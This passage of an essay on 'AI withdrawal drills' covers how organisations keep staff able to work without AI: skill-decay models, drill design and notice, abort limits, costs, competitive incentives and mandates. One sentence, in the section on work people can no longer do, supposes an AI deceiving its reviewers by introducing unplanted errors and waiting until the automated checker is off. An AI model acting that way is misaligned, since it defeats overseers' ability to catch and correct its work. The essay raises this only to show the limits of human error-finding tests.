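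*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) proposes a simpler rule: people should do 20% of tasks without AI, which would be one day in a five-day week. In the paper's simulation, this preserved 92% more ability than the baseline, which is not the same as preserving 92% of the original ability.

Their basic equation shows how fragile the rule is. Let α be the rate at which people learn from practice, β the rate at which they forget, and p the share of tasks they do themselves. Leaving out a small term for relearning from scratch, ability settles at:

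H = 1 − (β/α) × (1 − p)/p

In Park and colleagues' model, if people forget at a tenth of the rate at which they learn, doing 20% of tasks themselves preserves 60% of their full ability. But Park and colleagues estimate from school mathematics scores that the ratio of forgetting to learning is about 0.31. At that ratio, people who do only 20% of tasks themselves eventually lose almost all their ability, and they would need to do more than about 24% to prevent this. Nobody has measured the ratio for a control room. The model also uses the Polish colonoscopy study to estimate forgetting, although the doctors in that study were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI.

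An organisation may need more practice as its AI gets better. Gan and Gan compare imaginary organisations that each keep as much human skill as seems worth paying for. The one with the weakest automated checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The one with the strongest checker catches 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for practice. These figures come from a model with assumed costs, but the incentive is realistic. An AI upgrade is therefore a reason to hold the next manual drill sooner, though it doesn't invalidate last month's.

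Managers should also score the first attempt separately. In the spacecraft research, people improved after one warm-up and were back to full proficiency after five. If managers measure operators after a morning of practice, the result will overstate how well they would do in a real outage, when they would get no warm-up.

### How much to withdraw

Withdrawing AI from one task is the easiest drill to arrange and to stop, but people may pass it by borrowing help that would not be available in a larger outage. Suppose a company uses AI for forecasting, alarms and maintenance planning, and each task needs four people to do by hand. If only six people can do this work, and each knows all three jobs, the company can pass three separate drills and still be six people short when it loses all three systems at once.

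| What the organisation withdraws | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI for one task | Whether staff can do that task | Help from other AI tools |
| All AI at one site | Tasks that compete for the same staff | Help from other sites |
| One supplier's models everywhere | Products that contain those models without anyone's knowledge | Several suppliers failing together |
| All AI everywhere | Reserves that every site was counting on | Loss of ordinary software, and outages at other organisations |

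Failures at several suppliers can coincide. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported disruption from about 6:30 a.m. Pacific time on 3 September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*). The services recovered within a few hours, but a customer that had only practised switching between two of these suppliers could have lost both.

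A manual fallback can also fail because of ordinary software. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda recounts that Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day on 12 November 2026. The next day, the FAA stopped all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours. Both failures followed routine changes, and investigators have not linked either to AI. If the instructions for working without AI are in an online document, staff should keep a printed copy and use it in at least one drill.

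Shelby's scheme for financial firms helps to decide which uses of AI deserve the most attention. It sorts them by how much an important service depends on them and how easily something else could take over. A firm would often rehearse withdrawing AI from critical uses that have a fallback, and would need only light checks on minor uses that it could easily replace. Shelby also advises adding up all the uses of each supplier, because several minor tools can together be critical. Withdrawing one supplier's models for a day would test the firm's combined dependence on them.

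### Who takes part

People who started work after the AI arrived may never have learned the skill that a drill is meant to refresh. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned to use Trio, a library of ready-made code that was unfamiliar to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the entire answer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

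Shen and Tamkin (2026) report in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so even experienced people can miss out on learning something new. How they used the AI may matter too, since the seven people who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember six months later.

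New staff should therefore learn to do the work unaided before they join a drill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) lists ways to arrange this, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. At the chemical plant, a new operator might run the column by hand through several changes of feedstock before using the AI. That would take longer than teaching them to supervise the AI, but otherwise their first manual shift might be during a real failure.

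Drills can overstate how well a team works without AI if the same veterans always take part. Suppose a control room has 20 operators, six of whom did the job before AI. If managers pick four at random for a drill, the chance that none is a veteran is 21%. Once only two of the 20 are veterans, it rises to 63%. Managers should hold some drills using only operators hired since the AI was introduced, with a veteran watching and ready to step in.

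The rotation also has to include the people who coordinate the work. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh up the reviews and help reach decisions, rose by only 32%, so the load on each chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. An organisation could likewise have plenty of people who can check cases by hand but too few who can settle disagreements between them.

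American nuclear regulations offer a model for keeping individuals in practice. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take a yearly operating test. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI's work, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for those who fall behind.

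### How much notice to give

Staff should know the exact dates of an organisation's first live withdrawals, because managers need to arrange extra people and check that the AI can be restored. Once these withdrawals go well, managers can announce only the week, which leaves less room for special preparation but still lets people plan their lives.

If everyone knows that each quarter must include a drill, they can predict it when only one week remains and no drill has happened yet. Managers could instead give every week a 1 in 13 chance of a drill. This would average four drills a year, and no one could predict which weeks would have them, but about 35% of quarters would have none. A sensible compromise is to guarantee one drill each quarter and use the weekly draw to add an occasional extra.

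Complete surprise is best kept for tests that can't harm anyone, such as a simulated fault or a phone call to see who could come in at 3 a.m. An unannounced 72-hour withdrawal would show more about readiness, but it could leave people without childcare or rest. An organisation would need a very good record in announced drills before that risk was worthwhile.

Outsiders should usually get less notice than staff. If a bank announces that people alone will check payments on Tuesday, fraudsters will know when to try. The bank could instead leave the AI on but hide its results from staff, and let a supervisor hold any payment that staff approve but the AI flags as fraudulent. The bank could then measure its staff's unaided work with much less risk to customers, but it would still need a real withdrawal to find programs that stop working without the AI.

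### A year in a water company's control room

A hypothetical water company uses AI to run its pumps and valves, forecast demand and sort alarms. Its twenty operators work 12-hour shifts in five crews of four. They have already practised on a simulator, and simple local controllers can hold each pump at a fixed setting. The company might schedule its withdrawals for the year like this.

| When | What the company withdraws | Notice to staff | Main purpose |
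|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, for each crew | AI control of one district, for 4 hours | Exact date | Each operator's manual control |
| February, August and November | All AI in the control room, for 24 hours | The week only | Handovers between crews, in different seasons |
| April | One supplier's models across the company, for a working day | Exact date | Unknown uses of those models |
| May | All AI in the company, for 72 hours | Exact date | Tiredness, backlogs and competition for staff |
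| Twice a year, for each crew | AI in the simulator, after a false sensor reading | None | Working out what has gone wrong |
| One night in October | Nothing; a manager phones off-duty staff | None | How many could come, and how soon |

In each monthly session, two operators take control for two hours each, so everyone gets a turn every other month. If one operator kept control for the whole session, the crew would still practise monthly, but each person would get only three turns a year. The company should therefore record each operator's practice separately.

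The 24-hour and 72-hour drills would leave the control room without any AI for 144 hours a year, or 1.6% of the time. Each operator would spend about 12 hours a year in control during the monthly sessions and, on average, another 29 hours on shifts without AI. A reactor operator must be on duty for at least 224 hours a year, although that rule counts ordinary shifts with the usual equipment. Nobody knows whether a total of 41 hours is enough. If first attempts get worse from one session to the next, the company should add sessions, and if they hold steady for a year, it could try longer gaps between sessions.

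The abort limits have to leave time for a recovery. Suppose a reservoir must stay at least 30% full, can fall by 5 percentage points an hour at worst, and takes two hours to turn round. Operators would have to act by 40%, so a limit of 45% gives them another hour. The drill should stop if:

- any reservoir falls below 45%, or pressure stays below its minimum for five minutes
- a main bursts, or firefighters need extra water
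- fewer than three members of the crew are fit to work
- the operators can't explain an important reading

Any operator, or an observer from outside the control room, can stop the drill by saying so, and nobody can overrule them. The drill can restart only if both the supervisor and the observer agree. The company should check the list before each drill and postpone if it expects a storm or has an important pump under repair.

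After a stop, the local controllers hold the pumps, and the AI takes over only after an operator has checked that it has current readings. In a real emergency the AI may be the problem, so some simulator sessions should end with the crew recovering without it. The company records every abort as a test result, without blaming the person who called it, and repeats the drill on a reserve date about six weeks later.

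### Work that people can no longer do

People can no longer take back some work from AI because it must be done too fast or there is too much of it. Suppose a bank's AI examines 2 million card payments a day. At two minutes each, people would need more than 8,300 eight-hour shifts every day to do the same work. They would also be too slow, because a shop expects an answer within seconds. Gruetzemacher describes a similar problem with groups of AI systems that react to one another faster than anyone can intervene.

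Shelby calls a dependency like this "irreducible" if nothing else could take over either. The recommended response is to tell the board, plan how to leave the supplier, and design the software so that the firm can replace the model. Managers should not list human checking as the fallback, because people could not do it however much they practised.

The bank could instead test a smaller service. A hundred people working eight hours at the same speed could check 24,000 payments, or 1.2% of the total. The bank would need simple rules to pick out the riskiest payments for the staff and approve most of the rest. It could try these rules on last month's payments, where it already knows of many frauds, before letting them handle live payments for an hour.

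The bank would also have to decide how many honest payments it was willing to delay. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation that has lost its strongest checker can raise detection from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting false alarms on 20% of good cases instead of 5%. For the bank, that might mean holding 400,000 honest payments a day, far more than its staff could check. A drill on old payments would show managers this problem before it affected customers.

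When people can't produce the work but can still judge some of it, the organisation can test their judgement. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors, such as a wrong sign or an unsuitable statistical test, in research that reviewers have otherwise verified, then counting how many of the errors people find without AI. This tests only for errors someone thought to plant. An AI trying to deceive its reviewers might introduce different ones, and might wait until the automated checker was off.

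For the fastest systems, the most useful drill may be a short pause. A trading firm could stop its AI for ten minutes on a quiet day, check that every order has stopped, and see what its staff and customers do in the meantime. If even that would be intolerable, the firm could keep a small part of the business on simpler software that people understand and can run, and expand that part if it ever had to do without the AI.

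## Who pays for withdrawal drills, and whether competition allows them

Even a ten-minute pause costs a trading firm money, and rivals that don't pause may take some of its business. Whether firms hold drills depends on what the drills cost and on who would suffer if the fallback failed. Texas power companies, airlines, stock exchanges and Google have each found a different way to pay for them.

### What a drill costs

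Suppose the chemical plant switches off its AI for three days a year. Its costs might look like this.

| Cost | How it arises | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | Slower production for three days, at $100,000 a day | $300,000 |
| Standby staff | Five operators the plant would not otherwise employ, at $120,000 each | $600,000 |
| Training | 50 hours for each of 20 operators, at $50 an hour | $50,000 |
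| Accidents during the drill | A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50 million accident | $50,000 |
| Total | | $1 million |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the drill itself may not be the main expense. Most of the money pays for staff who can run the column, and the plant would need them in a real withdrawal even if it never rehearsed one. A manager looking for savings might cut those staff and keep the drill, which the plant would then be increasingly likely to fail.

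Staff may also dislike working without AI. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 experienced software developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was prohibited.

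METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more reluctant. Their reluctance also doesn't show how much time AI saves. METR's earlier experiment, in the first half of 2025, found that AI made tasks take 19% longer, and developers' own estimates of their speed can be unreliable. In the later experiment, new recruits took about 4% less time with AI, which could be due to chance. But the developers had held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. One did not submit work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. An organisation that lets staff choose their tasks for a day without AI would underestimate the cost of a real withdrawal in the same way.

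### Harm to the people served

A drill can also hurt the people an organisation serves, if the AI is safer than whatever replaces it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes in 271 million miles, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. The distance comes from *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). In March, Waymo (2026) reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, a drill that had people drive those miles for one day would lead to about 1.8 more injury-causing crashes.

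The real number would be lower if some passengers took a train or stayed at home. Independent research, as well as Waymo's own figures, supports its advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The ethical objection to such a drill is that it would injure some people now, including pedestrians and cyclists who never agreed to take part, so that others might be safer in a future emergency. This objection is weaker when someone can correct mistakes before they cause harm. A clinic could hide the AI's findings from a doctor during a colonoscopy, then reveal anything the doctor had missed before the examination ended. A crash can't be corrected afterwards in this way. A drill that endangers the public should prevent more harm than it causes, and its organisers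 should first check that no safer test would give them the same information.

### Four ways of paying

| Drill | Who pays | Why it happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas black-start tests | Electricity customers | Owners sign a contract and receive a standby fee | The fee depends little on the worst hours |
| Airline simulator training | Airlines | A rule binds all American airlines | Airlines have little reason to exceed the minimum |
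| Recovery tests in financial markets | Exchanges and their members | A rule requires joint tests | A firm can pass by doing very little |
| Google's planned outages | Google | Google suffers when its own services fail | Few firms bear so much of the loss themselves |

In Texas, owners of black-start units bid an hourly price for standing ready. ERCOT's *Black Start Services Request for Proposal* (2025), which covers 2027 to 2029, requires winning bidders to test every quarter and to have qualified staff on site or within an hour of it. ERCOT doesn't reimburse the tests, so bidders presumably include them in the price. Under ERCOT's *Section 6* (2026), the companies that supply customers pay for the service in proportion to the electricity those customers use. *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid* reports that the programme cost $13.7 million over the two years that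 included the 2021 freeze. One unit, owned by the power company NRG, accounted for more than $1.5 million of that, or about $86 an hour.

The fee depends on A, the share of the past six months in which the unit was available. According to the standard contract in ERCOT's *Notice of Submission of Administrative Revision Request* (2023), an owner receives the full fee if A is at least 85%. Below that, the owner receives:

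fee × [1 − 2 × (0.85 − A)]

A unit can be unavailable for 657 hours in six months, about 27 days, without losing any of the fee, which reaches zero when A falls to 35%. During the 2021 freeze, one of NRG's units was down for nearly two and a half days, which would lower A by about 1.4 percentage points. None of the owners whose units failed that week lost any pay. ERCOT can stop the fee and reclaim some past payments if a unit loses its certification, so owners have a stronger financial reason to pass tests than to stay ready through a storm. A contract for an AI fallback should give more weight to availability during the hours when customers are most likely to need the fallback.

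Airlines pay for their own simulator training, but none can undercut the others by skipping it, because an American rule has required it of all of them since 2019. Their practices vary more where the rule doesn't apply, and some airlines discourage manual flying in normal conditions.

The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, decided that "voluntary testing is insufficient" and in 2014 adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and some of their members to test together. eCFR's *SCI entity business continuity and disaster recovery plans testing requirements* requires each exchange or similar body to identify the smallest set of members it would need to run an orderly market on its backup systems. Those members must join a test at least once every 12 months, and the exchanges must coordinate their tests. An exchange's backup is of little use if the firms that trade there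 can't connect to it. SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) says the rule helps prevent absent members from undermining an exchange's recovery plans.

The trade association SIFMA coordinates a joint test each year (SIFMA, *Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test*). Markets Media (2023) reports that more than 80 organisations were available for that year's test, which included a simulated auction of government debt. Cboe, which runs several exchanges, scheduled its 2026 test for Saturday 24 October and warned that members who failed to take part could face disciplinary action. No firm loses trading to a rival while it tests, because the markets close at weekends, but hospitals and water companies have to operate every day.

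Google causes planned outages of Chubby without being paid or required to, because its own services failed when Chubby failed unexpectedly.

### When a firm has reason to drill

Let c be the yearly cost of drilling, L the expected yearly loss that drilling prevents, and s the share of that loss that would fall on the firm. Society gains from the drills if L > c, but a firm without rivals gains only if sL > c.

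Competition adds another cost. A firm that drills may have to charge more, or deliver late during the drill, and lose profit d to rivals that don't. If instead the rivals drill and it doesn't, assume that it gains the same amount from them. The firm will then drill only if:

sL > c + d

The plant's cost is $1 million a year. Suppose the plant has a 5% chance each year of suddenly losing its AI, and that a practised fallback would then prevent $50 million of damage, so L is $2.5 million. Let d be $0.75 million. The table shows the plant's gain compared with what would happen if nobody drilled.

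| Share of the loss that falls on the plant | Loss the plant avoids | Net gain if only this plant drills | Net gain if all its rivals drill too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.75 million | −$1 million | −$0.25 million |
| 60% | $1.5 million | −$0.25 million | $0.5 million |
| 90% | $2.25 million | $0.5 million | $1.25 million |

In all three cases, society gains $1.5 million a year from each plant that drills, because customers who move between plants are not a loss overall. At 90%, each plant drills regardless of what its rivals do. At 60%, all the plants would be better off if they all drilled, but each could do better still by skipping the drill and taking $0.75 million from the others. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which gives the plants good reason to ask for a mandate. At 30%, they would oppose a mandate, although society would gain just as much from it. Industry opposition is therefore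 weak evidence that drills aren't worth their cost.

A mandate works only if breaking it costs more than complying. At 30%, a plant saves $1 million by skipping the drill while its rivals drill. If the regulator catches half of the plants that skip, the fine has to exceed $2 million at 30% and $0.5 million at 60%.

Insurance can encourage drills if the law makes the plant pay for harm to its neighbours and customers. If the plant bears 30% of the avoidable loss itself, the other 70% comes to $1.75 million a year. An insurer covering that liability could offer plants that drill a discount of more than $1 million and still save money. Without the liability, the insurer would have no such claims to avoid. Insurance against the plant's own losses could even discourage drills if the premium is the same whether or not the plant drills.

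A large customer could get the same result through its purchasing terms. If a city buys water-treatment chemicals only from plants that drill, the 30% plant will comply as long as the contract earns it more than $1 million in profit a year. Texas uses a version of this method when it pays generators to stand ready.

A shared drill day reduces d, because customers can't avoid the disruption by switching to a rival that is also running by hand. That could be enough to persuade every plant to take part in the 60% case, but in the 30% case each plant would still be $0.25 million short even if d fell to zero. If ten plants slow down at once, their customers may also have nowhere else to buy, so the first joint drill should involve only part of each plant.

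### The debate about slowing AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories thought no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In the model's terms, they believed d was very large. The share s may be small, since much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people outside the company that built it. An American mandate would reduce d between American companies but not between American and Chinese companies, which is one of the main objections Axios describes.

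The pauses later that year suggest that this argument applies mainly to long slowdowns, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI bore an unusually large share of the risk after the Hugging Face break-in because its own models were responsible, and a two-week pause limited how much a rival could gain.

A drill in which staff practise halting a training run would take hours at most, so competition is a poor reason not to hold one. Switching off a public service for a week carries more competitive risk, because customers might move to a rival and stay there.

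Joint drills may also raise questions under antitrust law, which in the United States prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict about agreements to fix prices or reduce output. If rival AI suppliers privately agreed to switch off their models on the same day, they would be reducing output together, even if their reasons were good. Their customers could run much the same test without any agreement between suppliers, by blocking the models on their own systems.

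Rival users of AI would probably be less likely to break competition law if they agreed only on a drill's date and scenario. They should not agree on how much of the cost to add to their prices, or exchange details of their customers and spare capacity. These limits make it harder to find out whether ten plants are all counting on the same retired operators to step in. An independent body could collect each plant's list of backup operators and tell the plant only which of them are also on another plant's list.

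Regulation SCI avoids much of this difficulty by requiring the exchanges to coordinate. A law on AI drills could do the same by letting a regulator choose the date and the scenario. Firms could still misuse the planning meetings to discuss prices, but they would not need a private agreement to hold the drill.

### The case against mandates

A firm can obey a mandate without learning much. Cboe's *Member Participation Requirements* calls for each designated member to complete at least two trades on each exchange, and Cboe's trading desk can help arrange them. A firm could do this without showing that it can handle a normal day's business, and managers may then treat the pass as proof that the firm is ready, as the organisers of some military exercises did. Even so, two trades show that the firm can connect to the backup and send it an order that works. The SEC accepts that testing can't guarantee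 a plan will work, but considers a tested plan likely to be more reliable.

Small firms may find the cost harder to bear. When the SEC proposed the rule, it estimated that some members would pay almost nothing, while others would pay $24,000 to $60,000 a year for each exchange. Members without a connection to the backup would pay the most, and they tended to be smaller. At the top rate, a firm that used ten exchanges would pay $600,000 a year. A large bank could easily absorb that, but it might put a small broker out of business.

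Some in the industry thought these estimates were far too low. One firm put the cost of fully duplicating its connections at $5 million to $9 million a year, after an initial $7 million to $10 million. The SEC replied that backup connections did not have to be as good as the main ones. Several firms also warned that traders would respond by using fewer exchanges, which could weaken competition between exchanges.

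The SEC narrowed the final rule to the smallest necessary set of members, and Cboe chooses its participants partly by trading volume. This spares most small firms, but size would be a poor guide to which firms should drill for AI withdrawal, because a small company that runs a town's only waterworks needs a fallback more than a large one that writes advertisements.

It is also hard to show that a mandate is worth its cost. The SEC's proposal estimated that members would pay about $66 million a year in total, and the final rule didn't update that figure. One commenter estimated that brokers lost $374 million in commissions when Superstorm Sandy closed the markets for two days in 2012. On those figures, the tests would pay for themselves if they prevented one such closure every five or six years. But the SEC thought the loss was overstated, because some of the trading had only been delayed.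 If half the trading was only delayed, the tests would need to prevent one closure about every three years. Neither calculation includes the harm to investors who couldn't trade.

The best argument against a general mandate is that some fallbacks aren't worth rehearsing. A company can wait for its AI to come back before writing the next canteen menu, and no amount of practice would let a bank's staff check millions of card payments by hand. A day without Waymo's cars would teach little now, because most people still drive themselves. A better rule would cover services whose sudden loss would seriously harm outsiders and which people could realistically take over. It would also let a firm propose a safer test if a live withdrawal would endanger the public.

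Such a rule would cover the chemical plant but not, for now, Waymo. If driverless cars ever replaced most human drivers, a fallback would matter much more, but a day of human driving would be more dangerous because the drivers would be out of practice.
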